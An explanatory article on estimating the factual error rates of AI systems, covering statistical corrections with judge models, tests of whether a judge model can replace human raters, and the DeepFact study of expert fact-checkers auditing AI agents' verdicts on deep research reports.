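Suppose a system has produced 10,000 claims, and raters check a random 300 and find that 20, or 6.7 percent, are false. If the claims are independent, this estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, without using an automatic checker.

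Using the 300 ratings only to estimate the checker's two rates, then applying the formula to all 10,000 claims, gives a wider margin of about 3.6 points. The formula does not use the share of claims that the raters found false, which is the most useful information in the sample. The formula makes more sense when the human ratings come from an earlier study, provided the two rates still hold.

A better method starts with the human result and uses the checker to adjust it. One version, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes under the name PPI++, is

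estimate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the checker follows the raters, and is about 0.5 for the checker in this example. If that checker flags 12 percent of the sample but only 10 percent of all the claims, the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than the full set, so the estimate drops from 6.7 to 5.7 percent. The margin of error falls to about 2.2 points. Without the checker, reaching that margin would take about 480 human ratings, so the checker reduces the human work needed but doesn't replace it.

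Human ratings of a random sample can also reveal errors that the checker never catches. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model that found only about a fifth of the error patterns in a system for handling customers' transactions. If such a model flags nothing, the error rate could still be high, and only independent human ratings can show whether it is.

### Can a judge model replace a rater?

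These corrections estimate a system's error rate, but researchers may also want to know whether they can use a judge model in place of another rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this. At least three people and the judge model label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then has four steps:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, compare how well the judge model and the missing rater match the remaining raters. Count wins for each side, with ties counting for both.
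3. Test whether the model does at most slightly worse than the missing rater. The allowed gap is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more to hire.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the model and the left-out rater are each compared with the remaining raters on 100 claims. The model agrees with them better on 10 claims, the left-out rater does on 15, and the two tie on 75. Ties count as wins for both, so the model's win rate is 0.85 and the rater's is 0.90, a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. If the raters are experts, the limit is 0.2 and the gap is three standard errors below it, so the model passes. If they are crowdworkers, the limit is 0.1 and the gap is only one standard error below it, which is too close to rule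 out chance.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, depending on the prompt. On the expert summary ratings from Fabbri and colleagues, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency. Of these four qualities, consistency is the closest to factual accuracy.

When errors are rare, the basic test can pass a judge model that finds none of them. Suppose three experts check 100 claims and all find the same 5 false ones, while a judge model calls every claim supported. The model ties with each expert on 95 claims and loses on 5, so the gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02. The model passes easily, and would pass even with the stricter limit for crowdworkers. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which is the one to use for claims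 from modern systems.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from the same group, handles this example correctly. It draws many random samples of items with three human ratings each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one rating per item with the judge model's and recalculates alpha. By default, the model passes if there is statistical confidence that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than a tenth. In the example, alpha falls from 1 to about 0.48 when the judge model replaces an expert, so the model clearly fails. The raters don't all have to label the same items, which helps with long documents because each rater can check only a few.

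Omar and colleagues ran this test with 18 models on 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35 percent. The rate rose to 47 percent when a model could pass with any of up to five prompting methods, although trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Under this looser rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

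On the summary ratings from Fabbri and colleagues, agreement among three people had an alpha of 0.60. With the standard prompt, replacing one person's rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.65, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54, a drop that exceeds the test's limit. Newer models released around the same time can therefore differ in whether they are good substitutes for a human rater on the same task.

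Only one of the datasets, a collection of images with known labels, allowed a check against the truth. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test works only if the human raters agree to some extent. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when the raters' alpha was below 0.1, because the allowed loss grows as raters disagree more. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also suggest using about 100 items, and more when there are only two labels, as is common in fact-checking.

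Passing shows only that a judge model is about as good as the people in the sample. It would pass even if it missed the same 25 unfaithful story summaries that the freelancers missed in Subbiah and colleagues' study.

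## Experts checking deep research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked whether human labels are right, as tests of judge models usually assume. They asked specialists to check claims in their own fields and hid claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly.

The claims came from deep research reports, which are long, sourced reports that an AI agent writes after many searches. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a search engine. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer products that write these reports. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a report can score well for overall quality even if nobody can verify some of its citations.

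### Why one claim can take hours

Claim checkers such as SAFE work best when a short passage settles the matter. In a deep research report, one sentence may combine findings from several papers or make a comparison that no single paper makes, as Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains. (Several of the DeepFact researchers work at Amazon.)

Reading the cited source isn't always enough to catch an error. One report accurately repeated a cited paper's statement that researchers had proposed training special models to score long texts. The expert looked up the earlier work that the paper described and found that it had only used existing language models as judges, so the claim was false. Another report claimed that a 2024 trial called PILLAR had found that 75 percent of US participants preferred an HIV-prevention injection to daily pills. The expert checked the trial's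 registration, which listed it as still running, and the cited press release, which didn't mention it.

A report can contain hundreds of claims, and Huang and colleagues found that checking a single hard claim could take hours. Most must have been much quicker, since the whole project took a little over 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each, including later rounds of checking.

The checker also has to know the literature the report covers. In a pilot, someone who specialized in training language models by trial and error was slower and less accurate when checking a report about language models that use search, and vice versa. Checkers' attention also faded over long sessions.

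### Hidden claims with known answers

The experts in the main study were PhD students, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the field they checked. In the pilot, more senior researchers were often less familiar with fine details. Each expert wrote six research questions. Three AI systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, answered them, and the expert chose one report from each system to check. The test set has 15 reports from five fields, which implies five experts.

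The team selected about 40 claims per report, favouring those central to the report's argument and those that an automatic checker had doubted. Experts gave each sentence one of three labels:

- **supported**, if the evidence covers every part and no equally credible source contradicts it
- **contradictory**, if a reliable source refutes any part and nothing equally strong supports that part
- **inconclusive**, if no part is contradicted but at least one lacks good evidence

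About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests, with roughly four planted errors for every supported claim. To plant an error, the researchers took a sentence from a report and changed it, imitating mistakes they had seen in real reports. These are shortened examples:

| Mistake | Sentence in the report | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Credits one finding to Guo and another to Forsberg | Swaps the two names |
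| Wrong number | About one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 cells |
| Overstatement | Persistence was among the factors linked to better listening scores | Persistence was the primary factor |

The supported test claims were narrow statements with a citation. A language model and then a person had checked each one against its source. The experts knew that some claims were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they didn't know which claims were tests. When the researchers later revealed the test claims, the experts accepted 99.3 percent of the official answers.

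### What 60.8 percent means

The test set contained 143 hidden claims, of which 120 were planted errors and 23 were supported. Someone who labelled every claim unsupported without reading any would have got 83.9 percent right. The experts did worse, even though they had a financial reason to be careful. They got 87 claims right, or 60.8 percent. Depending on how many of the supported claims they judged correctly, they missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors.

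Experts' accuracy on ordinary claims could be much higher than the roughly 60 percent measured on this test. For example, an expert who catches 55 percent of unsupported claims and accepts 90 percent of supported ones would score about 61 percent here. But only 27 percent of the other claims in the test set were unsupported, and on that mix the same expert would be right about 81 percent of the time. As with automatic checkers, researchers should therefore report accuracy on unsupported and supported claims separately, not just overall accuracy.

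(The 27 percent isn't the error rate of the reports either, because the researchers deliberately selected doubtful claims.)

Even if the claims were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for all 143 claims and about 18 points for a single expert's roughly 29 test claims. The results could also differ with another five experts, and adding more claims per expert would not remove that uncertainty.

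Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A changed number may contradict the next paragraph and so be easier to find, whereas a model that misreads a paper may repeat the mistake throughout the report. But a swapped pair of names is probably harder to notice than a source that doesn't exist. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and warns that nobody knows how they compare with real ones. The AI systems in that test together found 93 of the errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, which a test built by altering sentences can easily leave out.

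### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement between raters can't show whether they are right. Suppose two raters are each right with probability a, independently of each other, and there are two possible labels. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

expected agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

The raters agree 82 percent of the time whether a is 0.9 or 0.1. Researchers normally rule out 0.1 by assuming that their raters are better than chance, but the agreement figure itself is not evidence for that assumption.

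Shared mistakes make the problem worse, as they did for the story summaries in Subbiah's study. By the formula, two experts who are each right 60.8 percent of the time and make mistakes independently would agree on only 52 percent of claims, which is low enough for a researcher to notice that something was wrong. But if they make the same mistakes, their kappa can be 1 even though their accuracy is still 60.8 percent.

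A second expert may not give an independent opinion. In the pilot for DeepFact, people whose specialty differed slightly from the report's topic often deferred to the first expert, which raised agreement without improving the labels.

Asking the same expert twice doesn't solve the problem. About a month after the main study, the experts labelled the ordinary claims again and gave the same answer 92.7 percent of the time. But they could see the AI agents' verdicts and explanations while relabelling, so they may have been persuaded by the same arguments both times.

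Hidden claims with known answers can reveal a mistake that raters share, because the right answer doesn't come from the raters. If two experts miss the same ten planted errors, they score zero on those claims even though they agree perfectly. This check only works for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

In *Kosmos* (2025), scientists also judged a sample of statements from an AI system that does scientific research, marking each as supported, refuted or unsure. The researchers then reviewed the "unsure" answers. If a statement had been unclear, they clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. This makes the labels more complete, but it doesn't catch false statements that a scientist confidently accepted.

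### Experts as auditors

Huang and colleagues then gave the experts a different job. They call the procedure Audit-then-Score:

1. An AI agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons.
2. If the verdict differs from the current label, the agent has to submit its evidence.
3. An expert compares the agent's explanation with the one behind the current label, and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger.
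4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

After working alone in the first round, the experts audited three agents in turn. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent that can search the web. The other two were versions of the team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and then asks detailed questions about each one. The experts didn't know how good the agents were, and they had been warned in their instructions that the agents made mistakes and that some of their own earlier labels were wrong.

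| Experts' task | Hidden claims right | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Audit SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Audit DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Audit DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the first round. In the end, the experts judged 130 of the 143 claims correctly, well above the 83.9 percent that anyone could get by rejecting every claim. To reach that score, they must have caught at least 107 planted errors and accepted at least 10 of the 23 supported claims.

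Auditing fewer disputes would have slowed the improvement in accuracy. When the researchers replayed the results with an expert checking only a random quarter of the disputes, accuracy ended at 76.2 percent. With three-quarters checked, it reached 89.5 percent, nearly as high as with all of them.

### Did the experts weigh the evidence?

An expert could reach a high score simply by accepting whatever a good agent proposed. Huang and colleagues give a breakdown that matches the first audit, and multiplying its percentages by 143 gives these counts:

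| Before the audit | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

Accepting every proposal would have given 104 right answers, or 72.7 percent. The experts got 115 right, so they weren't just deferring to the proposals. They chose the right side in 51 of the 63 disputes.

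Huang and colleagues conclude that the experts actively evaluated the agents' arguments. They may be right, but most claims in the test were unsupported, so experts who had merely become more suspicious could have done just as well. In each of the 63 disputes, one side said the claim was supported and the other said it wasn't. If the disputes had the same mix of claims as the whole test, always siding with "unsupported" would have been right in about 53 of them. Separate results for planted errors and supported claims would show which explanation is correct.

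The last row of the table shows a limit of the procedure itself. If an expert and an agent make the same mistake, they agree, so the wrong label stays. Later agents can challenge the label only if they don't make that mistake too.

Practice may also explain some of the improvement. The experts returned to the same reports three times, and the study had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without an agent. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that practice can improve accuracy a lot. Online workers used web searches to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their individual accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1 percent in the first wave to 82.7 percent in the third.

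### When an explanation misleads

Jain and colleagues also tested what happens when raters see an AI checker's work. They focused on 280 sentences where the checker was unsure of its verdict. The checker was right on only 60.5 percent of these, less often than the raters.

When the checker's verdict was right, showing raters only the search results and quotations it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the checker's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to about 85 percent when the checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence alone no longer made a clear difference, and showing the checker's full output with its confidence lowered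 their accuracy.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar effect among 162 members of the public. Participants judged short AI-written answers about three science articles, about 30 percent of which were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and a third had only a language model's explanation of the answer.

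| Participants saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Judgements right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people with the AI explanation accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The figures imply that they caught only about 40 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 74 percent for people with the article and 81 percent for people with the paragraphs. They were just as confident as the other groups.

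These participants weren't specialists, and the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. The DeepFact experts could compare the agent's label with their own earlier one and look up the papers, so they were better able to resist a bad argument. In the first audit, they gave up a correct label for the agent's wrong one in only 4 of 23 cases. Still, they saw the agent's verdict and reasoning, the kind of help that misled people in both other studies.

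Researchers can avoid this by hiding the automatic verdict. The two people who checked VeriScore's claims for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* worked this way. But experts then have to find the evidence themselves, which the DeepFact experts did badly. Jain's results suggest a compromise, in which the agent supplies passages and links but the expert decides before seeing its verdict.

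### Replacing the expert auditor

Huang and colleagues also had the agents audit one another. Each agent first checked the hidden claims alone, then compared its verdict and evidence with another agent's and chose between the two verdicts. In every pairing, the final verdicts were more accurate than those the audited agent had reached alone. Whether the auditor was the stronger or weaker agent made little difference, which suggests that the available evidence mattered more than the auditor's skill.

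The team plans to use agents for most future updates, with occasional checks by experts. Hidden claims will matter more then, because two agents built on similar models may share mistakes that disputes won't reveal. Requiring both an expert and an agent to approve each change didn't clearly help. It raised accuracy from 86 to 88 percent in the second audit and lowered it from 90.9 to 90.2 percent in the third, a difference of one claim.

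### Scoring a checker on labels it helped to change

The finished labels serve as a test for automatic checkers. DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1, matched 83.4 percent of them. The best general research agent matched 69.1 percent, and four older claim checkers, including SAFE, matched between 52.5 and 58.5 percent. About 59 percent of the claims are labelled supported, so a program that labelled every claim supported would have matched slightly more labels than any of the four.

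DeepFact-Eval had an advantage, though, because two versions of it had proposed changes to these labels and the experts had accepted some of them. The older checkers couldn't challenge any labels. SmolAgents had also proposed changes but matched only 68.8 percent of the labels, so taking part didn't guarantee a high score. Still, the size of DeepFact-Eval's lead is uncertain. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune the labels to the agents' style, and they plan a new expert audit whenever more than 5 percent of the labels have changed.

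Persuasion is a less likely explanation for the results of a blind check on ExpertQA, a collection of language-model answers that experts in many fields had already labelled. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with those experts on 90 of 200 sentences, but 14 of the 90 were things like conversational advice that nobody could verify. New experts relabelled 30 of the other 76 disagreements without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

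The original experts' labels were evidently often wrong where they disagreed with DeepFact-Eval. But the new experts could use language models as well as search engines, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval. They also didn't check any of the 110 sentences on which DeepFact-Eval and the original experts agreed, where both could have been wrong.
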